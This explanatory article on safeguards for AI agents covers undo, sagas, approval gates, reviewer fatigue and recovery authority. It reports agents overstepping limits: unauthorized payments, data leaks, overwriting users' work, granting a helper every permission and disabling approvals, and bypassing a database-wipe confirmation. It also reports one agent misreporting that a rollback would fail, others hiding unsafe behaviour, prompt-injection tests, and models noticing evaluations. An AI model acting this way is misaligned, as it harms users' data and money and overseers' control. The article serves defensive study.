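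*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives exact criteria for when each operation is safe, based on the record of what the agent has done. It also proves that leaving out any whole part of that record can change the correct answer. Developers who keep only a branch's final state may therefore be unable to tell whether merging it is safe.

A branch contains only what the software can copy. If the agent sends an email from a branch of the customer database, a real customer receives it. A system called Atomix therefore holds outside actions until the work is committed. This works for emails, but some tasks can't continue without an answer from outside. For example, an agent can't plan the second night of a trip until it knows whether the first hotel has a room.

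### Sagas

For tasks of that kind, the agent has to act in the world step by step and be ready to compensate for the steps it has already taken. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a method for databases in which long transactions hold on to data and delay shorter ones. It splits a long transaction into a series of small ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating steps run to amend the ones that did.

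Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $400. Before it starts, the developer pairs each step with one that compensates for it.

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the room | Release the room |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card $400 | Refund $400 |
| 3 | Confirm the booking with the hotel | Cancel the booking |

Steps 1 and 2 succeed, but at step 3 the hotel replies that the floor is closed for repairs. Step 3 had no effect, so it needs no compensation. The software goes backward through the others, and the full sequence is:

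**reserve → charge → confirm (fails) → refund → release**

If the card company keeps a fee of 3%, the failed booking has cost $12.

The reverse order protects the customer if a compensating step fails. If the software released the room first and the refund failed, the customer would have paid for a room that somebody else could take. If it issues the refund first, a failed refund leaves the room on hold while the software retries. It has to keep retrying, so the list of completed steps must survive a crash, and each repeated refund request must carry the same reference number so that the card company pays only once.

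A lost reply needs different treatment from a refusal. If the connection drops during step 3, the hotel may have confirmed the booking. The software should ask the hotel before compensating, or it may refund a guest whom the hotel still expects.

Others can see a saga's intermediate states. While the room was on hold, another traveler may have seen that the hotel was full and gone elsewhere, and no compensating step can reverse that.

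### Sagas run by language models

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to groups of agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, with five bookings in order: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. The compensating step for each booking is to cancel it and pay any fee the company charges. SagaLLM stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and prices outside the model, because nobody could cancel the bookings without them. It also records which bookings depend on which others, so that it can work out what to cancel if one fails.

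Their experiments in March 2025 show why the record of completed steps should be kept outside the model. In one scheduling puzzle, a driver named Pat reached an airport at 12:40 p.m. to collect wedding guests, and an accident slowed all traffic there from 1 p.m. When asked to replan, DeepSeek R1 had Pat set out for the airport again shortly after 1 p.m., as if the first drive had never happened. A model that loses track of completed steps can't reliably choose which of them to compensate. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a log is still worth keeping because it takes little effort.

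SagaLLM's compensating steps remain untested. Chang and Geng present four planning problems as case studies, in which no agent booked or canceled anything, and they report no success rates for SagaLLM.

### Looking for a way back before acting

A saga relies on a compensating step defined in advance. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues that scores each action's reversibility, looks for a way to undo a change when the agent proposes it. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls, then searches its hand-written rules for a sequence of steps that would restore that state. If it finds none, or only one that scores too low, it blocks the call.

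Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each combination of model and company had 150 runs. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 at the airline, while the two strongest did worse there. At the shop, the score of one large model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

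The losses at the shop may have come from POLAR blocking requests the agent is there to fulfill. It most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers request frequently but POLAR's rules treat as irreversible effects on the outside world.

The gains at the airline may not come from the search for ways to undo changes. Kang and colleagues tested a variant that kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline has no such rules, so this variant refused nearly every change, yet it improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. This comparison used only one small model. POLAR also never carried out any of the inverse sequences it found, and the task score doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

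### Effects that stay behind

These methods restore only what the agent's software controls. Fokou acknowledges that Chronicle can't reverse a sent email or a call to another company's service, and Chen and colleagues name outside interactions as an obstacle to perfect undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for governing agents, therefore defines rollback as both returning to a checkpoint and running a compensating action for each change that has already taken effect. It lists six ways to interrupt an agent and rates rollback the hardest to support.

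Going back to a checkpoint can add to the damage, because it removes the agent's memory of what it did after that checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new cloud credential, returns to an earlier checkpoint before recording it, and then requests another. The first credential may still work, but the agent no longer has the identifier needed to revoke it.

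If an agent returns to a checkpoint and repeats a payment, the customer pays twice. Services usually prevent this by attaching a reference number to each request and ignoring any request whose number they have already seen. This works for an ordinary program, which repeats its request exactly. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, and details can differ even at settings meant to make its output repeatable. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. In all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint after a payment, the agent created a new reference number and the bank paid again. No payment was repeated in ten runs without a restoration.

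According to *UndoBench*, widely used agent tests don't show how well an agent recovers when an outside system fails partway through a task. *UndoBench* therefore measures recovery separately from the ability to finish a task, using 36 tasks and 36 faults from eight areas of business.

Part of the remedy is to have the software, rather than the model, generate reference numbers. If the software derives each number from the order and the step, such as "order 1047, first charge", the bank will recognize a repeated request even if the model words it differently.

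ACRFence adds a log of irreversible outside effects, which a return to a checkpoint doesn't erase. After a restoration, a second model compares each new call with the log:

- If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, such as the same amount to the same person, the agent receives the old answer and nothing runs again.
- If it differs in substance, the software blocks it, shows what happened before and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
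- If it relies on a single-use approval that the agent has already spent, the software tells the agent so. The service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones as well.

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but did not build ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call. If it mistook a new payment for an old one, a supplier would go unpaid. Crab also returns stored answers to a restored agent so that it doesn't repeat completed actions, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026). Such protection is not yet standard. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they examined, and none ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once.

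The log also has to survive if the program that writes it fails, so it needs to be stored separately, as backups are. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes an agent program that keeps its recovery records in the same process as everything else. The program lost every session in which the test caused a fault.

Some outside effects can be reversed only if the service that received the call offers a way to do it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests extending the reversal arrangements that already exist in some industries. For example, two users could let their agents make a deal on the condition that an independent party reverses it if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other. Someone would have to review reversal requests, and users may watch their agents less closely if others bear the cost of mistakes. A cancellation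 fee would leave part of that cost with the user.

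## Approval before destructive actions, and how often agents attempt them

Some outside services offer no way to reverse a call, and no service can reverse a disclosure, so the main protection is to stop such actions before they run. An *approval gate* holds a proposed action until a person or a rule allows it. Unlike a delayed command, a gated command doesn't run if nobody responds.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found of this and three related behaviors had minimal real-world impact. But no backup can retrieve a form from the organization that received it. A person who reviewed the completed form first could have stopped the submission.

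When an action can be undone, approval and recovery each protect against failures of the other. If a reviewer approves the wrong deletion, soft deletion still lets someone restore the data. But if a reviewer mistakenly approves a disclosure, nobody can take the information back.

### Sorting the calls

The gate belongs in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls:

1. The model proposes a call, and the software looks at the tool and its arguments (the details of the request, such as a file name).
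2. A rule assigns the call to a class.
3. Harmless calls run immediately.
4. For any other call, the software shows the request to a person and waits. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each of their five classes.

| Class | Suggested policy |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Run |
| R1, restorable | Run, then notify the user |
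| R2, compensable | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Never run without explicit authorization |

A budget could, for example, let a travel agent's software incur up to $100 a day in cancellation fees without approval. The implemented gate is simpler. It requests approval for actions in classes R2 to R4 and leaves the agent program's existing rules in force for the other two classes.

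The tool's name is often not enough to classify a call, since one database tool may both read rows and erase them. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore move a call to a milder class only if it matches a narrowly defined safe form. Their software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the result shows only that the code follows those rules.

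Developers can also instruct the model to request approval before certain actions. This is weaker than a gate in the software because it works only if the model recognizes the action and stops. The protection therefore depends on how models behave, which OpenAI has measured in several ways.

### Overwriting a user's work

One of OpenAI's tests places a user's changes in the files a model is working on and checks whether the model completes its task without overwriting those changes. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Terra and Luna were cheaper versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives these scores, where 1 is best.

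| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI calls Sol's avoidance score slightly below GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. One possible reason is that OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without those prompts so that it could work more independently. According to the card, GPT-5.6 is also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates are low.

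The combined score matters because a model that did nothing would score 1 for avoidance. If both scores cover the same runs, GPT-5.5 still failed at the task in half of the runs in which it avoided destroying the user's work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a harder test with long sessions in which a model had to undo its own changes while keeping those made by a simulated user.

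| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reversed its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the first test but almost always failed the other two, so a good avoidance score is weak evidence that a model can undo its own mistakes. Even GPT-5.5 managed a perfect reversal only about half the time. An agent that tries to fix its own mistake may therefore do more damage, and restoring a checkpoint saved by the software is safer.

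### Asking before acting

OpenAI also gives its models a written *confirmation policy*, which lists when they must pause for the user's approval while operating a computer. The scores for following it are high:

| Type of action | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

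OpenAI doesn't say how many of the errors were missed confirmations and how many were unnecessary ones. Only missed confirmations let a harmful action through, but users who get unnecessary ones learn to click without reading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test of the model, which was released in September. The tasks were set in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management programs, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to confuse the model. Every task could be completed safely. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome, with and without the confirmation policy.

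| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

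Destructive actions disappeared from the results, leaving mostly payments, leaks and messages, which, unlike destruction, backups can't repair. The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions but did not reduce Astra's leaks. A model has no reason to ask for approval if it doesn't identify an action as a disclosure, so a gate that checks where data is going would help more with leaks than a better-worded instruction.

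A model that scores 0.0% may still take the action occasionally. If it makes no mistake in *n* independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 500 clean runs, that is 0.6%, or six failures per thousand equally difficult tasks.

Comparisons between companies are scarce. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that on its hardest business scenarios, which include deleting data, Astra had unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Tenten gives these rates as 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, which would put Fable 5.1 at about 9.5%. When an automated reviewer checked the models' actions, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. OpenAI designed the test and used it during Astra's training, so the comparison isn't neutral.

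In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, clearer warnings may not be enough to prevent them. There seems to be no published score for a Claude model on a test comparable to OpenAI's overwriting test.

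### A score on hard cases and a rate in daily use

Sol's 17% failure rate doesn't mean that it ruins one task in six. OpenAI put a conflicting change into the tasks on purpose, and most ordinary tasks contain none. A rough estimate for daily use is:

**overwriting rate = share of tasks with a conflict × failure rate when there is one**

If one task in 1,000 has such a conflict, Sol would overwrite somebody's work in 0.001 × 17% = 0.017% of tasks. If users and several agents share the same files and one task in ten has a conflict, the rate is 1.7%. The test score is the same in both cases, so it is useful for comparing models but can't be used alone to predict how many accidents a company will have.

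OpenAI uses simulation to estimate how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary work. It takes conversations from its own staff's past coding tasks, removes the last step and has the new model produce that step again. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so the new model's actions can't damage real systems. A monitor then rates any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading passwords to an unapproved service.

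In the April card, OpenAI reported a level 3 rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5. In the September card, it reported 73 level 3 flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%) in 54,218 tasks. The April rate isn't comparable with the September rates because the tasks changed and the monitor went from 6 categories of misconduct to 11.

Sol's 0.135% rate is less than a hundredth of its 17% failure rate on the overwriting test, but rates this low still matter. At Astra's rate, a company that gave an agent 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six level 3 flags daily. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Changing approval settings should therefore require approval too.

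The simulation has weaknesses. When another model was asked to tell real sessions from Astra's, it picked Astra's as real 42.6% of the time, while perfect imitation would give about 50%. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer level 3 flags for Astra after excluding these sessions, which reduces the concern but can't rule out suspicions that the model didn't write down.

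### Labels supplied with the tools

An approval gate needs information about what each tool does, and the obvious source is the tool's maker. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets the maker attach hints saying, for example, that a tool only reads data, may destroy data, or reaches outside systems. The standard warns against relying on hints from an untrusted source.

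Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and compared them with the labels in their own registry, which they could do for 481 of the 536 tools. The hints and labels differed for 118 of the 481, about a quarter. The hints gave a more severe class for 85 tools and a milder one for 33.

For a gate that asks for approval at R2 and above, the hints and the registry lead to different outcomes for 61 tools. By the registry's standard, a gate that relied on the hints would ask unnecessarily about 41 of them and fail to ask about the other 20. Ten of those 20 had hints marking them as read-only but are listed in the registry as irreversible.

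Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates into "compensable". Some of the 118 differences are also probably errors in the registry, since Sufi's review changed about half of the draft labels he rated. A company can use the hints and the registry cautiously by taking the more severe label when they disagree and manually checking the few tools its agents use most.

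### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how often different gates would have interrupted an agent. They used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public test suites. One was τ²-bench, the simulated customer service that Kang and colleagues used for POLAR. The other was AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the text an agent reads, such as a line in an email telling it to send money. Such an attack appeared in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

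The attack succeeded in 47 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of those runs and left the other 18 out of the comparison. They then counted where each rule would have paused for approval.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
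| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 | 118 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that can send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes tools for reading web pages, because a web address can carry information. If an agent requests a page at an attacker's site and the address contains a customer's password, the request discloses the password to the attacker.

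The guard paused all 29 attack actions, while the rule about writes paused 18, and the guard needed only nine more approval requests in the harmless runs. All 11 extra pauses depend on treating web reads as possible exposure. When web reads were counted as ordinary, the guard also paused 18. A cruder rule that asks about every web visit paused all 29 too, with just seven more requests than the guard. The gain therefore comes from treating web reads as a possible leak, and tracking the session adds little in this sample.

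The approved list was empty in this test, so every web address counted as suspicious. A company that approved the sites its agents normally use would get fewer approval requests, but an attacker who could post or receive data through one of those sites would get past the guard.

Saving a copy of a private file before adding text to it let the software skip the approval, but this barely reduced the number of requests. In harmless runs, requests fell from 1,904 to 1,903 because only one action qualified. Agents that edit files all day should benefit more, since these test suites contain few such edits.

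The replay counts pauses rather than prevented attacks. It can't show whether the person would have refused, and it doesn't account for what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent asks for approval of every file write and command by default. This is safe in principle, but asking so often can make the checks ineffective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some developers turn off all the checks with an option named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

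Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure quoted by Resilient Cyber. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Measuring users' attention requires a test that includes commands known to be dangerous.

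Hyrax reports that testers in an Anthropic test blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an automated check that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during a session.

If people refused attack actions at the testers' rate, they would have refused about 4 of the 29 that the session guard paused. This estimate combines two different experiments, so it is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of pauses overstates the protection.

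Anthropic has since made the classifier-based "auto mode" the default on most of its plans, though Hyrax notes that it remains optional for large companies and for developers using the API. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% in the test is so wide that it is hard to dismiss. But the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and a classifier that misses one kind of command is likely to miss it every time, so backups and undo are still necessary.

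People seem to review better when they see more at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, according to Hyrax, which infers that developers read plans carefully. Some of those rejections surely concern taste or design rather than danger, but they still show that people read the plans before answering. This favors approving a complete list of changes, as with Terraform's saved plans, over approving commands one at a time.

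The number of requests also limits how long a reviewer can spend on each one. The session guard produced 1.57 requests per harmless run. A team whose agents complete 200 such runs a day would receive about 315 requests, and reading each for 20 seconds would take an hour and three-quarters. That time would be better spent reviewing the few unrecoverable actions for several minutes each, while recoverable actions run without approval.

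Those few requests should state the effect plainly. Tenten recommends showing the target, the scope and the expected change. A tired reviewer learns almost nothing from "Delete volume 7f3a?" but would find it hard to approve "Delete the production database, with 41,000 bookings and no copy elsewhere?" out of habit. The software should look up these facts itself, because an agent that mistakes production for staging will describe the deletion as harmless.

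### Two people for the gravest actions

A company can require approval from two people for a handful of actions, ideally those that remove the means of recovery or cannot be undone, such as purging backups, shortening a retention window, destroying an encryption key, closing a cloud account, or sending a large payment or a customer list to outsiders. AWS introduced peer review for production access after the incident with its agent Kiro.

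Requiring two approvals protects against an agent only if the agent can't give either one. Each person should approve from their own device, with a credential or physical key that the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent working in a developer's browser could click the approval button itself. As with a timelock, any later change to the command should cancel both approvals.

A second reviewer adds less than one might expect if both are inattentive. If each misses 86.4% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test, and they err independently, both miss:

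**0.864 × 0.864 = 0.746, or about 75%**

If each is careful and misses only 10%, both miss 1%. Independence is doubtful, though, because both may read the same misleading description, or the second may trust the first. The formula for backups that share a cause of failure also applies here. If half of each careful reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, the chance that both miss the danger is:

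**(0.5 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525, or about 5%**

That is five times the figure for independent reviewers. The second person should therefore check the target directly in the storage service instead of reading the first person's summary, and should decide before seeing the first person's decision.

Two-person approval is slow, and it fails when one of the two is asleep or on holiday, so a company needs more than two people who can approve. Someone who works alone has no second approver. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, would have to ask somebody outside the business or rely on a waiting period. Stopping an agent or canceling a deletion should never require a second person's approval, because more damage can happen during the delay.

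## Which safeguards hold when a capable agent does not respect them

Two-person approval works only while the agent can't use either person's device. Other safeguards have similar weaknesses. Somebody can usually shorten a retention window, empty a trash folder or lift a lock, and the agent may be able to as well. An agent that has misread its task rarely tries any of this, but one that treats safeguards as obstacles or intends harm might.

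The case for letting even such an agent work freely rests on four premises:

1. The worst result of any one action is limited.
2. Somebody notices the harm while there is still time to reverse it.
3. The agent cannot reach the recovery authority, which is the power to restore data or to shorten, purge or switch off a safeguard.
4. The harm falls on things that people can restore.

If all four premises hold, a company can tolerate the agent's mistakes without proving that the model is trustworthy, because it can reverse each one at a limited cost. But the premises must hold for the particular system and task, and each can fail.

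### Low-stakes decisions

The argument resembles an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behavior over a long time matters. An AI in such a situation may behave badly for a while after its circumstances change, but people then retrain it on what happened, and its behavior improves before anything irreversible occurs.

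Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, assuming the AI acts well afterward. Let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before training takes account of what happened. Over *T* decisions, the AI's total result should fall short of a well-aligned AI's by at most a constant times:

**ρ × k × √T**

Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions. Taking the constant as 1, the limit after 10,000 decisions is 10 × 100 × 100 = $100,000, the same as if every decision went as wrong as possible. After a million decisions the limit is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision, a tenth of the worst case. Such a limit has been proved for mathematically simple (convex) learning problems, and Christiano argues less formally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

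Infrastructure can reduce both *ρ* and *k*. If staff reverse a deletion by noon, the organization loses a morning of work instead of a database, which lowers *ρ*. Noticing mistakes sooner lowers *k*. But the average loss falls in Christiano's setting because the AI learns from its mistakes, and restoring a backup does not change how the agent behaves. If nobody corrects the agent, total losses grow in proportion to the number of actions it takes.

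Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume low stakes in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent works in a data center with no outside connection, and it sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data center, which limits how many actions the agent can combine toward one end. Buhl and colleagues say part of their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm.

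Most companies can't adopt the reset, because their agents make changes that are meant to last. They can reset a test system or a branch every night, but not their customers' accounts.

### Small changes that add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the sum. Suppose an agent that maintains customer records makes 100 wrong changes a day, each to a different record, and nobody notices for 90 days. The company keeps old versions for 60 days. By then the agent has made 9,000 wrong changes, and the old versions from the first 30 days are gone:

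**100 × (90 − 60) = 3,000 changes past recovery**

No single action damaged more than one record. Stopping the agent on day 90 doesn't end the loss, because old versions keep expiring while staff decide what to do. If deciding and restoring the records take another 10 days in total and nobody pauses the purge, the total rises to 4,000.

The next table assumes an immediate restoration and the same 100 wrong changes a day.

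| Days until someone notices | Lost with a 30-day window | Lost with a 60-day window | Lost with a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 122 | 9,200 | 6,200 | 3,200 |

The first and last rows use Mandiant's figures for how long intruders went undetected in 2025. The median was 14 days overall, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who typically take remote jobs under false identities.

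Even changes inside the window may be hard to reverse. Restoring everything from a 60-day-old backup would discard two months of legitimate work, so staff have to restore different records to different dates. Google warns that bad data also spreads, as other records copy it or come to depend on it. To find the wrong changes, staff need a log of everything the agent did, stored where the agent can't edit it and kept at least as long as the old versions. Mandiant describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at companies that kept logs for only 90 days.

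Rate caps don't solve this problem. A cap of 100 changes an hour still allows 216,000 in 90 days. A limit on *unreviewed* changes works better, because the agent has to stop until somebody has checked a sample of its work. Suppose it makes 10,000 changes a day, of which 100 are wrong, and a person checks 50 at random each day. The chance of finding nothing wrong in a week is:

**0.99³⁵⁰ = 0.03, or about 3%**

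About an hour of checking a day would probably reveal the problem within a week instead of three months, if the person checking can recognize a wrong change.

Programs can do some of the checking. Google's validators compare stored data with rules that should always hold. Gmail has several, each of which has found real problems, and its developers count on them to reveal inconsistencies within 24 hours. A Google Drive validator checks that the files match the folder listings, and in 2013 it automatically repaired mismatches that would otherwise have been an emergency. Validators use a lot of computing power, including a significant part of Gmail's.

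Validators are good at finding missing or contradictory data, but they can miss a plausible error that breaks no rule. If an agent replaces a customer's address with another real address, the record still looks valid. Google also suggests an alert when total deletions exceed an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates. That would catch a runaway program but miss 100 extra deletions a day at a large company.

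Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own proposal, saying that some checks might miss "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors". Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. Even there, he writes, the situation could deteriorate in tiny steps that people don't understand. The second premise therefore requires both a complete log and someone who can tell from it that something is wrong.

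A failure rate that looks small to one company can also mean many failures across society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures in a system used millions of times, and that a failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves. Suppose one tool call in a million does harm that nobody notices in time. A company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have one such case about every 100 days. Across a billion calls a day at many companies, there would be 1,000 a day, even if each company had limited its own losses.

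### Who can switch a safeguard off

The third premise requires checking, for each practice, who can shorten it, purge what it keeps or switch it off. If the agent can do any of these with its own credential or one it might find, the practice protects mainly against accidents.

Soft deletion often fails against an agent that does not respect it. Microsoft's Azure Backup keeps deleted backups for an extra 14 days, but Microsoft warns that a compromised account with the right permissions can turn soft deletion off before deleting them. The NCSC recommends that no customer account be able to delete or overwrite soft-deleted data, because an attacker will be using a customer account.

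A confirmation step does not hold if the agent can supply the confirmation itself. Prisma makes software that connects programs to databases. According to Prisma's documentation, when a coding agent tries to run the command that wipes a database, the software blocks it and requires the user's explicit consent. After the user consents, the agent sets a variable that records the consent and runs the command again. This may well stop a careless agent by telling it to ask, but an agent that ignores the message could set the variable without the user's consent.

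In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) writes that agents often disregard warnings and that the error message itself may name the option that overrides the protection. Prisma 8 therefore removes the command for wiping a database. Its update command can still delete data, but the option to accept this covers only the deletions listed in the current plan. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credential from connecting to the database directly. Removing the credential blocks the routes that depend on it, including those that remain after a dangerous command is removed. Prisma plans a service that changes the database's structure remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the power to do so.

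A compliance lock holds almost completely against an agent that does not respect it, because in AWS's storage service the only way to defeat the lock is to delete the account. The power to delete the account is therefore part of the recovery authority, and the agent must not have it.

A copy can also survive where its owner can't use it. If an intruder takes over the root login of a customer's backup account, AWS explains, the backups become inaccessible even though they are still safely stored. PocketOS had the same difficulty for a different reason. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a way to put the authority elsewhere:

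1. The customer sets up a second organization, a group of AWS accounts with its own logins, only for recovery.
2. An administrator there appoints a team of approvers and decides how many must agree.
3. The owner of the backup vault links the vault to that team.
4. In an emergency, an account in the second organization requests access. If enough approvers agree, it can restore the backups but not change or delete them.
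5. Unlinking the team from the vault requires the team's own approval.

Without the last step, whoever controlled the main account could remove the team and then attack the backups. An administrator can still change the team's membership, so the administrator's login needs as much protection as the approvers' logins. AWS also stores the team's details only in its Northern Virginia region, so recovery in other regions depends on that region.

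NCSC also has a rule against access policies that restrict backups to a single account, since anyone who controlled that account could lock everyone else out. People with authority over backups must also be willing to use it. At Replit, the agent wrongly told the owner that a rollback would not work, and an owner who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

### Harm that no copy repairs

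The fourth premise excludes some tasks. Waghmare and Sufi argue that "there is an undo command" is not a sufficient reason to let an agent act alone. They say a sound claim also includes a boundary that keeps out irreversible effects on the outside world.

For disclosure, only the safeguards that act beforehand help, such as narrow read permissions, caps on reading and delays on outgoing messages.

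Leaking an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is a special case of disclosure. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, so the owner won't see an outage. A company can replace a leaked password, but changing its own weights doesn't disable the stolen ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among its new protections. Encryption helps as long as whoever copies the files can't also get the key.

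Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to the physical world as hard to recover. If an agent sets a vaccine freezer to the wrong temperature, somebody can correct the setting in seconds, but the vaccines may already be useless. They can be replaced at a known price, so the loss may be compensable. A freezer thermostat that can't be set above a fixed temperature would prevent the loss, as long as the agent can't change that limit.

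Restoring data doesn't reverse harm to people. Suppose an agent that dispatches ambulances changes an address by mistake. Restoring the old address takes one command, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrived late. A company therefore has to classify an action by its effects on people as well as by its effects on a database.

### Three kinds of agent

An agent can violate the assumptions behind a safeguard for different reasons. A *careless* agent misunderstands its task but stops when something blocks it. A *task-driven* agent means no harm but tries to get around safeguards that block its task. A *hostile* agent chooses actions because they do damage, and may attack the means of recovery first or wait for retention windows to close.

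The second kind has been observed. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe behavior in 64.9% of runs in which agents met ordinary errors. In half of these cases, the agents didn't report the behavior to the user.

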